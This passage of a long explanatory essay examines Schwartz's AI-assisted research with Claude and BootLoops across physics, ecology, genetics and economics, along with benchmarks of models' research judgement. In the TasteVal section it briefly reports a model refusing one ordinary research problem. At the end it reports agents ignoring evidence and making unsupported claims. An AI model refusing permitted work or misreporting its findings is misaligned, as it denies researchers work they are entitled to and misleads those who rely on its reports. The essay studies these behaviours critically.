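or less than one in a billion billion. With only ten digits, by contrast, about 33 wrong formulas would match by accident, and an agent that searched for long enough could present any of them as a discovery.

Real integrals have far more unknowns. With 300 coefficients of the same size, there are about 10⁶⁹¹ possible formulas, and an enormous number of them would match 30 digits at any one point. The samples used in the fit must therefore contain at least 691 digits in total. The final test is reliable because it checks the one formula chosen by the fit at new points. If that formula is wrong, it has only about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of matching 30 digits at a given new point. Even if an agent tried a million formulas at that point, the chance that a wrong one would match is only about 10⁻²⁴.

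The weakest assumption is that wrong formulas give patternless values. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which agrees with a whole number to within about three parts in 10³⁰. The whole number would have passed as the exact value in a test that required 29 digits, and would only just have failed Schwartz's test. This near miss has a deep mathematical reason, so it isn't chance in the ordinary sense. Testing at several points protects well against such coincidences, because one would have to occur at every point. Many of the 30 integrals also agree to more than 100 digits.

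Both calculations could also share a mistake. If the agent copied the diagram incorrectly, it might find a correct formula for the wrong integral. BootLoops has a program that compares the integral with its diagram before the work starts, and the independent calculation repeats an important step. These precautions make a shared error less likely, but counting matching digits can't detect one.

Schwartz cautions that numerical agreement is not a proof. The difference hardly matters to a physicist who wants to predict a collision, but for a mathematician who wants to know why the formula is true, the agreement is only a reason to start looking for a proof.

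### From particle physics to a coin

The main example of a transfer between fields involves the evidence integral, which in Bayesian statistics is the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the possible values of the model's unknown parameters. Scientists use it to compare explanations.

Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, in some particular order. If the coin is fair, the probability of exactly that sequence is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. If the coin may be biased and its chance of heads is x, the probability is x⁷(1 − x)³. We don't know x, so we average over all its values from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior). That average is the evidence integral:

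Z = ∫ x⁷(1 − x)³ dx, with x running from 0 to 1

Multiplying out the bracket gives x⁷ − 3x⁸ + 3x⁹ − x¹⁰, and integrating each term gives

Z = 1/8 − 1/3 + 3/10 − 1/11 = (165 − 440 + 396 − 120)/1,320 = 1/1,320

The sequence is therefore about 1.3 times as probable under the fair coin as under the coin of unknown bias. Schwartz's example has eight heads, which gives an evidence integral of 1/495 and favors the unknown bias by 2.1 to 1. By a common convention, ratios below three are hardly worth mentioning, so neither result is much evidence for either hypothesis.

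Physicists can rewrite a Feynman integral as an integral of polynomials raised to powers, and the evidence integral has the same form. In the coin example, the polynomials are x and 1 − x, raised to the powers 7 and 3. In the simple integral used above to explain the bootstrap, they are x + 1 and x + s, each raised to the power −1. The diagram determines the polynomials in a Feynman integral, and the powers depend partly on how many times each internal line counts. In an evidence integral, the polynomials come from the explanation being tested, and the powers are the number of times each outcome occurred.

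Because the form is the same, a shortcut from physics works in both. Physicists usually use equations that connect integrals whose powers differ by whole numbers, rather than calculating thousands of related integrals one by one. For the coin, an extra head multiplies the evidence Z by (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). After seven heads in ten tosses this is 8/12, so an eighth head on the eleventh toss changes Z from 1/1,320 to 1/1,980. One can find Z for any sequence by starting with no data, where Z is 1, and multiplying by simple fractions.

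Statisticians have long known this rule for a coin, and using it doesn't require particle physics. The transfer becomes useful when there are several unknowns. Biologists who want to know how four species are related have to compare three possible trees, each with five branches of unknown length. The evidence for a tree is a five-dimensional integral of polynomials more complicated than the coin's. Schwartz reports that the result is still an exact fraction for standard simple models of how DNA changes.

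For about 30 years, biologists have estimated these integrals with Monte Carlo methods, which use random samples. The simplest version for the coin picks random values of x between 0 and 1 and averages x⁷(1 − x)³. The estimate is typically off by about 1% with 10,000 samples and about 0.1% with a million. Each extra digit takes 100 times as many samples, so 30 digits would take about 10⁶⁰ samples.

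An error of 1% is acceptable for the coin, because the two explanations differ by about 29%. Exact evaluation matters more when two explanations are nearly tied. If symmetry makes two trees equally probable, an exact program returns identical fractions, while sampling can only show that their probabilities are close. Sampling can also miss a region that contributes a lot to the integral and still pass the usual reliability tests.

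The exact method has a serious limit of its own, because the computation it requires grows steeply with the number of species. Schwartz gives exact results for trees of four or five species. Five species have 15 possible trees and ten have more than two million, and the integrals add further work. Many studies compare dozens or hundreds of species, and for those the older sampling methods are still the practical choice.

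### A check on the answer is no check on the question

The coin's evidence integral is exactly 1/1,320 only if the statistician starts by treating every bias as equally likely. Most coins are close to fair, so a statistician might prefer to give middling values of x more weight, for example in proportion to x(1 − x). With that weighting, the same seven heads give an integral of exactly 2/2,145, which is about 23% larger. Either answer would pass a numerical check to 30 or 300 digits, but the check can't help the statistician choose between the two starting assumptions.

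The ozone example has the same limitation. US law allows 70 parts per billion of ozone in outdoor air, and the rules require dropping any decimals from each place's three-year figure. A figure of 70.9 therefore becomes 70 and passes, although ordinary rounding would make it 71, which fails. Exact arithmetic can identify the places that pass only because of this rule, but it can't establish whether 70 is a safe limit, which depends on medical evidence.

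In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) summarises a 12-week study in which 936 autonomous agents at 35 human-operated labs produced 936 studies, each with code and data. Raters compared these with recent papers by people, without knowing which were which, and scored the agents' studies higher for rigour but lower for novelty and significance. The agents worked far more independently than Schwartz intends with BootLoops, so the result doesn't test his method. Still, one would expect these scores from researchers who are very good at checking their answers but less good at choosing questions.

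## What specialists made of the results

The main test of Schwartz's remedy was outside physics, where he couldn't judge the results himself. In three months he and his 19 collaborators worked in 18 fields, from ecology to linguistics. Almost every specialist he consulted told him that Claude's mathematics was sound, but that the field had little use for the answer until someone who knew the subject changed the question.

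### The 36 manuscripts

Schwartz's team turned 36 of its roughly 400 candidate problems, about 9%, into draft manuscripts, producing almost three a week. Zinner reports that all 36 are still being explored and verified.

In his paper on BootLoops, Schwartz cites 17 companion manuscripts, 11 of them on subjects outside physics and computing:

| Subject | Co-authors |
| --- | --- |
| How species are related (two manuscripts) | Scott Edwards and Paul Lewis |
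| Whether mixed data come from one population or several | Subhabrata Sen |
| Bursts of gene activity in single cells | Martin Hemberg |
| Mutations under natural selection | Michael Desai |
| The rise of oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere | David Johnston |
| Designs for clinical trials | none |
| Medicare's star ratings | none |
| The US ozone standard | none |
| Shared authorship in the Federalist Papers, Shakespeare and the Bible | none |
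| How the Voynich Manuscript was written | none |

Schwartz may have had expert help with the last five too. He thanks 23 people for advice and collaboration, including the political scientist Gary King and the linguist Joe Pater. But an adviser doesn't vouch for a result the way a co-author does, so these five have less specialist backing than the rest.

Zinner also reports that Claude favoured old, highly cited debates when it looked for problems, such as the one over the Voynich Manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in a script nobody can read. A model learns from text, so its knowledge is presumably greatest on questions that people have already discussed at length. Researchers may have lost interest in some of them.

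When Claude claimed a breakthrough in a field Schwartz didn't know, he couldn't tell whether it was one, according to DeepTech. His numerical checks could show that a formula was wrong, but not whether anyone wanted it, so he began looking for specialists, one field at a time.

### A forest in Panama

The ecology project began with neutral theory, which Stephen Hubbell presented in a 2001 book. The theory is meant to explain why some tree species in a forest are common and others rare. It assumes that every tree has the same chances of dying and reproducing, whatever its species, so a species becomes common by luck. Few ecologists think this is literally true. They use the theory as a baseline, because a pattern that luck alone can produce isn't evidence of anything else.

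In 2005 Rampal Etienne published an equation for the probability that chance would produce a particular list of species counts. The probability depends on the amount of immigration into the forest, I, and the diversity of the surrounding region, θ (theta).

A forest of two trees shows how the equation works. The two trees share an immigrant ancestor with probability 1/(I + 1), and are then the same species. Otherwise they descend from separate immigrants, which belong to the same species with probability 1/(θ + 1). The probability that the two trees are the same species is therefore

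1/(I + 1) + I/(I + 1) × 1/(θ + 1)

With I = 3 and θ = 4, this is 0.25 + 0.15, or 0.40.

For a plot of 20,000 trees, the equation has to cover every possible number of immigrant ancestors, from one per species to one per tree, and its terms involve enormous numbers. According to Schwartz, ecologists usually estimate the result by random sampling, although an exact rule connects the probability for large counts to those for smaller ones. DeepTech reports that nobody had solved the equation on large real data in 20 years. Claude did so and applied it to Barro Colorado Island in the Panama Canal, whose tropical forest is one of the most closely studied in the world.

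Measuring how fast a forest is changing takes more than one census, and researchers have recounted the trees on the island's main plot about every five years since the early 1980s. The calculation indicated that the mix of species there changes 4.5 times faster than neutral theory allows.

Luck sets no strict speed limit, so "allows" here means roughly "would lead us to expect". Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 trees belong to one species, and that whenever a tree dies, the offspring of a randomly chosen tree replaces it. Each replacement has a 4.75% chance of adding a tree to the species and the same chance of removing one. After 5,000 replacements, the average squared change in the species' count is

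5,000 × 2 × 0.0475 = 475

so a typical change is the square root of 475, or about 22 trees. If real changes were 4.5 times as large, a typical one would be about 98 trees. But under pure luck it is the squared change that grows in proportion to time, so "faster" could also mean that the square is 4.5 times as large. A typical change would then be about 46 trees, or roughly twice what luck predicts. Either would be hard to put down to chance if many species showed it.

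Schwartz excitedly took the result to James O'Dwyer, a plant biology professor and expert on neutral theory. O'Dwyer admired the technical work but said, in the words Zinner quotes from the essay, that the result would likely "be met with a shrug by many ecologists". They already knew, though less precisely, that chance alone couldn't explain how fast real forests change.

Other research on the island suggests why. Ecologists had long tested neutral theory there without solving Etienne's equation at full scale. Alroy's *What's really happening on the Barro Colorado Island 50 ha forest plot?* compares four distributions of species abundance in one-hectare pieces of the plot, and a new one predicts the counts better than neutral theory's and two other standard ones. Ecologists have also recognised that such counts can't show how much luck matters, because different mechanisms can produce similar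 counts. Some had moved on to models in which species differ, for example in how they compete for light when a tree falls.

O'Dwyer then proposed a better use for the calculation. If it shows how much change luck would produce, ecologists can subtract that amount and study the rest, which comes from competition, selection and other differences between species. In the example above, if the ratio of 4.5 refers to squared changes and the causes act independently, luck accounts for 475 out of about 2,140, or 22%, which leaves 78% to explain.

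The subtraction can't provide that explanation, because the remainder also includes the effects of weather and disease, and any mistakes in the censuses. A severe drought in 1983, for example, killed more trees of some species on the island than of others. O'Dwyer, Schwartz and Claude then built a minimal model of the lives of trees to account for the remainder. DeepTech reports that the model agrees well with the observations and that they are trying to extend it to other forests. That agreement is weak evidence, since they already knew what the model had to explain in this forest, and the other forests will be a much fairer test.

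This case exposes a weakness in the criteria for a Claude-shaped problem: a problem can meet them even if its answer is of little interest. The field had been stuck on Etienne's equation, an exact method existed but required a lot of programming, and the answer was presumably easy to check. A calculation can go undone for 20 years because it is too hard or because nobody needs it badly enough, and a model that searches old papers for unsolved equations will find both kinds of calculation.

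### Pairs of mutations

The genetics project also began with an old formula. Geneticists who compare many people's DNA can count how many mutations appear on just one of the sampled chromosomes, on two, on three, and so on. If the mutations don't affect survival, the standard theory predicts that for every 600 that appear once, about 300 appear twice and 200 appear three times. Natural selection keeps harmful mutations rare, so their counts fall faster than this.

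A 1992 formula describes how much faster this happens. It contains an integral over the mutation's unknown frequency in the whole population, much as the evidence integral for a coin averages over the coin's unknown bias. Schwartz writes that ordinary computer arithmetic fails when selection is strong and the sample is large.

Claude solved the integral exactly and applied the solution to gnomAD, the largest public database of human genetic variation, using the protein-coding DNA of about 730,000 people. Each person has two copies of most chromosomes, so the formula covers about 1.46 million copies. When a mutation is on exactly half of them, the formula includes the number of ways to choose that half, which has roughly 440,000 digits, while standard computer arithmetic can't store a number with more than about 308.

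According to DeepTech, Claude was very enthusiastic about the results. Schwartz was unsure and wrote to three biologists before he brought in Michael Desai, a colleague at Harvard. Desai praised the mathematics but thought the original question had limited scientific value. The solution does have one practical use. Several popular programs use counts like these to estimate how harmful mutations are, and Schwartz's paper proposes checking them against the exact values to find where they stop being accurate.

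Desai suggested studying pairs of neighbouring mutations on the same chromosome instead. Counting mutations one at a time ignores their arrangement, which carries information about how chromosomes have mixed over the generations. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so mutations that are close together usually stay together. A crossover, in which two chromosomes swap everything beyond some point, can separate them. Gene conversion, in which one chromosome copies a short stretch from its partner, can also separate them by replacing one mutation but not its neighbour.

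Gene conversion matters most for mutations that are close together. Suppose that it starts twice as often as a crossover at any given place, and that each copied stretch is 300 DNA letters long. If two mutations are 100 letters apart, a crossover separates them when it falls at one of the 100 places between them. A conversion separates them when it covers exactly one of the two, which happens for 200 possible starting places. Because conversions start twice as often, they separate this pair four times as often as crossovers do. For two mutations 100,000 letters apart, conversions add only about 1.2% to the separations from crossovers, so a geneticist who studies only distant pairs could easily leave gene conversion out without noticing.

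To study the pairs, Claude brought in new tools, including certificates for inequalities, which come from computer-assisted proof in pure mathematics. A certificate is a short calculation that lets anyone confirm, without testing every value, that an inequality always holds. For example, x² − 4x + 5 equals (x − 2)² + 1, which is never less than 1 because a square is never negative.

Claude then analysed 5.7 billion pairs of neighbouring mutations in the genomes of 113 Gambians from the public 1000 Genomes Project. The pairs deviated from the standard model of ancestry, and gene conversion could explain about 95% of the deviation. For instance, if the standard model predicted a correlation of 0.50 between two mutations and the data showed 0.30, gene conversion would account for 0.19 of the 0.20 difference.

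DeepTech calls this important because almost all classic analyses of linked mutations, whether they reconstructed ancient populations or searched for disease genes, ignored gene conversion completely. This is a bit overstated, since by the early 2000s geneticists had already proposed gene conversion as a reason why nearby human mutations are less closely correlated than expected. The estimate that it explains nearly all of the deviation is new, and would be a good reason to add gene conversion to the standard methods.

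The estimate is less certain than it would be with 5.7 billion independent pairs, because the same mutation appears in many pairs and all the pairs come from 113 people in one population, who share much of their ancestry. Other processes can also affect mutations that are close together. For example, a single copying error sometimes creates two mutations side by side. Geneticists could test the 95% figure by repeating the analysis in other populations and by comparing how well such processes and gene conversion explain the same data.

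### Numbers in 4,452 economics articles

The economics project started from a job economists had already defined, checking the replication packages that leading journals require from authors. These packages contain the data and programs behind an article, and checking them takes editors a lot of time. Schwartz worked with the economists Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Jesse Shapiro of Harvard on a workflow in which a language model does the checking. The team downloaded every package they could find for articles published since 2000 in five top journals, 4,452 in all. DeepTech reports that the workflow translated about 30,000 programs from commercial software such as Stata and MATLAB into open-source code, ran them, and compared the results with almost every number in the articles' tables.

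The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles, or 78%. An article counts if at least one number in its main text or appendix doesn't match the rerun. This is a demanding standard for a long article. If each number independently had a 1% chance of a mismatch, an article with 150 numbers would have a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 78%

of containing at least one. The headline figure is therefore compatible with 99% of the numbers being right.

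Reproduction rates look very different when counted by individual result instead of by article. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) describes a similar exercise with articles from two business journals. Of 301 results with a printed value, the authors' own code reproduced 279 exactly, or 93%. Even at that rate, an article with 20 independent results would have a 78% chance of at least one mismatch.

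A mismatch can occur even if the original researchers made no mistake. They may have posted a slightly different version of the data, or their program may use random numbers. The model may also have interpreted or translated the original code incorrectly. Schwartz and colleagues say that reproducing the published numbers is partly a check on the workflow itself. They had not finished the calculations for many of the appendices, so the total may change.

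The finding would be more useful if it separated these causes. Schwartz's BootLoops paper describes a finer system for checking published numbers, with four outcomes: the number can be reproduced from the published inputs, it can be reproduced only by adopting conventions the publication doesn't state, the published information doesn't determine it, or there is no way to examine it at all. Economists would react quite differently to 3,460 articles with unstated rounding rules than to 3,460 with wrong tables.

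The workflow also tested how much the results depend on small amounts of data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit changed at least one estimate by more than 100%. But a change that large can be unimportant when the estimate is close to zero. An effect that rises from 0.01 to 0.03, for example, has grown by 200% and may still be too small to matter.

The search for better methods is the most relevant to Schwartz's argument. In 1,324 articles, or 30%, the workflow found a way to improve a calculation using known mathematics or a better algorithm, and in 308 of them the improvement was more than tenfold. It found ordinary programming improvements in 1,535 articles. For 923 articles, it also proposed extensions that fit the authors' original aims and assumptions.

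These figures support Schwartz's claim that useful methods often exist without reaching the people who could use them. They come from almost the whole output of five journals for which packages were available, rather than from a few cases he chose. But a faster calculation usually doesn't change the conclusion of an economics article. It may still help a researcher whose program takes less than an hour instead of ten to try analyses that used to be impractical. The workflow can't determine whether economists will find the 923 extensions worth reading.

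### Are the specialists the matching piece?

O'Dwyer's role in the forest project resembled that of a matching section, which lets energy pass between two mismatched systems. He saw how Claude's calculation could help with ecologists' questions about why species differ, and the calculation needed little change.

The project arguably had two matching pieces, Schwartz and O'Dwyer. Engineers sometimes put two matching sections in a row because this keeps reflections low over a wider range of frequencies. According to DeepTech, Schwartz joked that he had become a "Claude operator" whose job was to translate Claude's formulas for O'Dwyer. Schwartz knew the mathematics and had learned how to work with Claude, O'Dwyer knew the forest, and neither could easily have done the other's part.

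Desai's contribution fits the comparison less well. He replaced the question with his own, and Claude needed different data and new tools to answer it. A matching section adds no energy of its own, but Desai contributed an idea new to the project, studying neighbouring pairs, and everything afterwards depended on it. An engineer can also calculate the right matching section from the two impedances, but nobody could have worked out Desai's suggestion from descriptions of Claude and genetics.

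These reactions bear on whether the problem was a mismatch or a missing ability. Claude could carry out the better projects as soon as someone proposed them, so it had the ability to do the work, but the first choice of question wasted it. However, although Claude had read far more ecology and genetics than Schwartz, it didn't see that the first answers would bore ecologists and geneticists. In genetics, it was enthusiastic about a result that Desai considered minor. The specialists made up for this failure of judgement.

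The economics project is the best example of overcoming the mismatch through choice of problem alone. Economists had already written down that the programs should reproduce the published numbers, and they had supplied the materials in a form a computer could run. Little was left for a specialist to translate, because journals had done much of that work years earlier by adopting rules on replication packages. A field that wants more from models could similarly publish its open questions with the data and a test for the answers.

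Schwartz's experience also suggests asking a specialist before doing the calculation. O'Dwyer knew how ecologists would react as soon as he heard the result, and he could probably have said so at the start. But specialists' time is scarce. Spending two hours on each of 400 candidate problems would take a specialist 800 hours, or 20 full working weeks. Waiting also meant that Schwartz had a working calculation to show people who might have ignored a vague proposal from a physicist.

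### Who chose the cases

Schwartz selected these cases, took part in them and described them on the website of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Zinner adds that he has been working there as a visiting researcher. O'Dwyer and Desai became his co-authors, so their later support for the projects isn't independent either.

The specialists' first reactions are better evidence. O'Dwyer had no stake in the forest calculation when he predicted an indifferent response, and Schwartz published that prediction although he had good reason to hope for a better one. Even Anthropic acknowledged in its summary of the essay that the early results were often unremarkable. A purely promotional account would probably have left that out. The essay is therefore fairly convincing about what went wrong at first, but less convincing about the value of the later results.

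The lack of information about the other 364 or so candidates is a bigger gap. By reporting 36 manuscripts out of 400 candidates, Schwartz is open to the complaint he makes about autonomous AI scientists, that their builders pick the best of many trials. He may have rejected most of the others after a quick look, as any careful researcher would, but if Claude worked on many of them for days and got nowhere, its success rate is much lower than the manuscripts suggest. A list of the candidates, with the reason for dropping each one, would settle this.

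BootLoops is open source and the genetic data are public, so anyone with the right training can rerun the calculations, whatever they think of Schwartz's ties to Anthropic. Whether the redirected results matter is harder to settle, and will depend on the judgment of ecologists and geneticists who had no part in them.

### Drift towards what models can do

If scientists choose problems to suit a model, research may drift towards whatever the model does well. *Anthropic reinvents the hamster wheel* (2026) raises a similar objection to Anthropic's Claude Science, arguing that such tools promote repetitive and uncreative research. Its author is a natural scientist with more than ten years' experience of experiments and statistical modelling.

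The 36 manuscripts give this worry some support. Claude leaned towards old debates, and each project had to suit exact calculation or large-scale programming. Even O'Dwyer's better question began from a result Claude had already produced. An ecologist who started with the forest might have asked something else, such as how its animals spread seeds, which exact integrals would not help answer.

Schwartz could reply that scientists have always chosen problems they have the tools to solve. Biologists learned a great deal about genes from fruit flies, which they chose partly because the flies breed quickly and fit in a bottle. Combining existing methods is also neglected work, so a shift towards it could correct an imbalance. This is a good reply as long as other scientists keep working on questions that don't suit models, but it is weaker if thousands of scientists make the same choice at once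 because they use similar models with similar biases.

Some evidence of narrowing comes from before today's models. Zinner describes a study of 41 million papers in six natural sciences, which Nature published in January 2026. It found that scientists who used AI advanced faster, but that research using AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics. Most of those papers predate generative AI, so the study can't show what happens when researchers work as Schwartz does.

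The same study raises a concern about where future specialists will come from. Papers that used AI had about two junior scientists on average, compared with nearly three on other papers. Junior researchers who adopted AI became project leaders about 1.4 years sooner, judging by when they first appeared as last author, so some of them clearly benefit. But Schwartz now gives Claude the kind of assignment he might once have given a graduate student, and he writes that he still doesn't know how to train students. His method depends on people like O'Dwyer and Desai, who learned what matters in their fields over many years of research. If fewer students get that experience, fewer people will eventually be able to recognize when a model's answer is dull.

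### More papers than people can read

In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor question the common view that AI will greatly speed up science as researchers adopt it at every stage. They argue that producing papers isn't what holds science back. If progress depends on people absorbing and testing new ideas, a flood of papers can slow it down.

On 1 October 2026, the day Schwartz's essay appeared, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI. At that rate, one person would need 18 months to post all 36 of Schwartz's manuscripts, which took three months to produce. Schwartz has put the companion manuscripts on the BootLoops website, which has no such restriction, but readers still have limited time to read them.

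Schwartz's numerical tests and the specialists he consults remove many wrong or pointless results before anyone else sees them. Other people can use the same free tools without taking the same care. A physicist who skipped the conversation with O'Dwyer could have sent an ecology journal a correct but unremarkable paper, leaving its reviewers to work out that it was unremarkable.

Models can also help with the reading. The economics workflow checks far more numbers than human editors could, and a journal might run it on every submission. Editors would still have to find out whether each mismatch mattered. At half an hour for each of the 3,460 flagged articles, that would take 1,730 hours, or about 43 working weeks.

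Researchers could add to the load by writing up each of the 923 proposed extensions as a separate article, but they don't have to. Cowen (2026), in *Merging LLMs and economics research*, suggests that in some cases the paper itself will eventually become less important. Economists could then take the data and programs behind a study, ask a model for the extension they need, and read only that result. This would reduce the number of papers, but journals would have to find another way to decide which results deserve trust.

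## Whether models are acquiring research judgement

The mismatch Schwartz describes could last as long as language models do, or it could apply only to the models of autumn 2026. Which is true largely depends on whether models are acquiring research judgement, the ability to choose a question, recognise when it is the wrong one, and tell whether an answer matters to a field. *TastyBench* (2025), an early attempt to measure this ability, distinguishes choosing a good problem from "tactical taste", meaning designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and interpreting the results. Models have improved very quickly at tactical taste, but there is less evidence about how well they choose problems, and it is less encouraging.

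### Eight problems in AI research

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured tactical taste by giving models and human experts the same eight open-ended problems in AI research. They keep those problems secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one they didn't use. In that problem, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million to train a small language model on. The score depends on how well that model predicts clean text, averaged over the nine languages. An equal split would give each language about 55 million tokens, but the pool contains only about 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text and how much spam to throw out, and training a model is the only sure way to test a choice.

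Jaffe and Sherburn split the work to measure the choice of experiments separately from programming skill. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. It is not told whether the description came from a person or a model. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to spend four to 16 hours reading about their subject, and then worked under the same rules as the models, with no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the standard.

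If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a given score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to matching the best expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

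The 2.3 figure is uncertain, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between problems. Opus 5.5 also refused to work on one of the eight problems, so its figure comes from the other seven. But its attempts cost an average of $282, while an expert's cost $9,123 including pay. A bigger budget might well have improved its results.

A model's lead in efficiency can also be much larger than its lead in results. Suppose an expert scores 60 points after 10 hours, 80 after 20 and 100 after 40, and a model scores 20 points more at each of those times. The model reaches 100 in half the time, so its compute multiplier is 2, but its final score of 120 is only 20% higher. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores instead, they found that models' results relative to the experts' had doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

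They also looked for new ideas. A model with web access sorted 540 of the models' submissions by how much they added to the published literature, and found no new components in any of them. A search of about 1,600 further experiments found none either. But the experts' submissions had no new components either, and 72% of them were new combinations of known ones. So a lack of invention doesn't distinguish models from experts, at least over 40 hours of computing. And Schwartz thinks models should be combining known components anyway.

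The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because the process is partly random. If scores typically vary by one point, the best of 20 useless changes, each tried once, will seem to improve the score by nearly two points. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

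### Taking the score away

These problems suit models in one important respect, because scoring is reliable and usually takes less than ten minutes. A researcher soon finds out whether an idea worked, while ecologists and historians of science have no feedback this quick and reliable.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by removing the score from four of the problems. The model was told that a hidden score existed, but not how the organisers calculated it, and it had no sample of the test data. Nobody gave the experts this harder version, so the multipliers below compare models without a score to experts with one.

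| Model | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Each model lost half its efficiency or more. This test is close to the experiment that could separate a mismatch from a missing ability. The result supports Schwartz's first premise, but not firmly, because with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. It also can't establish that the premise applies only to models, since the experts might have lost half their efficiency too.

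The table also gives some evidence that the gap is closing. Opus 5.0 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score and more than nine times as efficient without it, so the improvement extended to problems that lack a quick check. The newer model was also better at deciding how to measure success, which is part of research judgement. Both models made up their own tests in almost every run, but Opus 4.5 mostly took them from its own training data, and those tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the organisers were using.

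Models are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments, a skill that can save researchers computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn described 1,173 finished experiments to several models and asked them to predict the scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

None of this tests whether a model can find a problem worth solving, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge, because they chose all eight problems themselves. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a comparison Anthropic made on real research sessions, in which Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a better next step than the human researcher in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos did so in 60%. This doesn't test the choice of problem either, because a next step can be excellent even if the project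 is pointless.

### Two black-hole problems

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes, both related to the search for a theory that combines gravity and quantum mechanics. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) calls them the Hawking–Page transition and the modular bootstrap.

In 1983 Stephen Hawking and Don Page studied a model universe that traps heat. They showed that as it gets hotter, the gas inside abruptly turns into a black hole, much as water boils. Physicists later learned to describe such a universe with a quantum theory that has no gravity, an equivalence called holographic duality. They can use this theory to study a universe so small that spacetime has no definite shape, where calculations with gravity fail. A transition happens there too, and physicists wanted to know whether it is also abrupt.

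A 2003 study reduced the question to two possible outcomes, one abrupt transition or two smooth ones, but nobody finished the calculation. The answer depends on the sign of one number. Near the transition, the system settles wherever its free energy F is lowest. F depends on a quantity u, which is zero for the gas and larger for the black hole:

F = a u² + b u⁴

The number a falls as the temperature rises. If b is positive, the lowest point of F stays at u = 0 until a reaches zero, and then moves away gradually. If b is negative, F can become lowest at a distant value of u while a is still positive, and the system jumps there. When a = 0.01 and u = 1/2, F is about 0.009 with b = 0.1 and about −0.004 with b = −0.1. F is zero for the gas, so in the second case the gas is no longer the most stable state.

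Claude found that b is −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ², according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026). λ measures how strongly the particles interact, and the calculation applies when they interact weakly. Since λ² is positive, b is negative, and the transition is abrupt at this extreme as well.

The other problem belongs to the modular bootstrap, which is related to the bootstrap in the nine-loop calculation. Physicists use it to rule out theories that break a symmetry every consistent theory of a certain type must have.

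People chose the Hawking–Page question. Physicists had stated it and its possible answers in 2003, so Claude didn't have to recognise that it was worth asking. Claude still needed a good deal of tactical judgement. Reed (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems*, reports that copies of Claude worked together like a small research group, did almost every part of the calculation independently and checked their mathematics against known results. EconoTimes adds that a physicist checked several known cases, and that another Claude calculation reached the same answer by a different method. Less than a year earlier, Schwartz had to tell Opus 4.5 which checks a specialist would make.

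### A paper on quantum gravity

Eight days after Anthropic's post, a Stanford physicist claimed a quantum theory of gravity in a paper that credited GPT-6 Astra in its acknowledgements. OpenAI's chief executive and its president shared the paper. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls its author a serious physicist but says the work "doesn't even come close" to its goal.

Oppenheim objects mainly to the paper's starting point. The paper replaces the ordinary quantities in the equations of general relativity with quantum ones, in the hope that a sensible theory results. In quantum theory, unlike in classical physics, position times momentum differs from momentum times position. One classical formula can therefore become several quantum theories, depending on the order in which the quantities are multiplied, and none is guaranteed to lead back to general relativity.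 The original version of this programme stalled in the 1980s. Oppenheim finds that the paper avoids a few of the old problems and either assumes the rest away or doesn't mention them.

If he is right, an able model and an expert can work together on a hard subject without either addressing why an approach failed before. The case doesn't show what GPT-6 Astra would have chosen to work on by itself, but it does suggest that human supervision doesn't guarantee good judgement, even when the supervisor knows the field. Oppenheim still thinks AI will probably work on quantum gravity successfully in time.

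### Agents that ignore their own results

Judgement also includes changing one's mind when an experiment doesn't turn out as expected. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a chemistry study from April 2026 in which agents did this badly. The researchers gave agents tasks such as working out which chemicals are in an unknown solution. The agents could use tools that simulated experiments or, in some cases, ran real laboratory equipment. The researchers then labelled every step of 619 attempts.

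In 68% of attempts, the agent ignored evidence at least once, and in 53% it made an unsupported claim. When evidence contradicted an agent's view, the agent used it to change its output only 26% of the time. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, said that even clear evidence against a line of investigation didn't make an agent change its hypothesis or plan.

The 68% may sound worse than it is, for the same reason as the 78% of economics articles with a mismatch. If an agent has 20 chances to ignore evidence in each attempt, it only has to do so 5.5% of the time to produce the 68%. Careful people would probably have a few lapses too. The 26% is harder to excuse because it covers only the occasions when the agent had a reason to change course.

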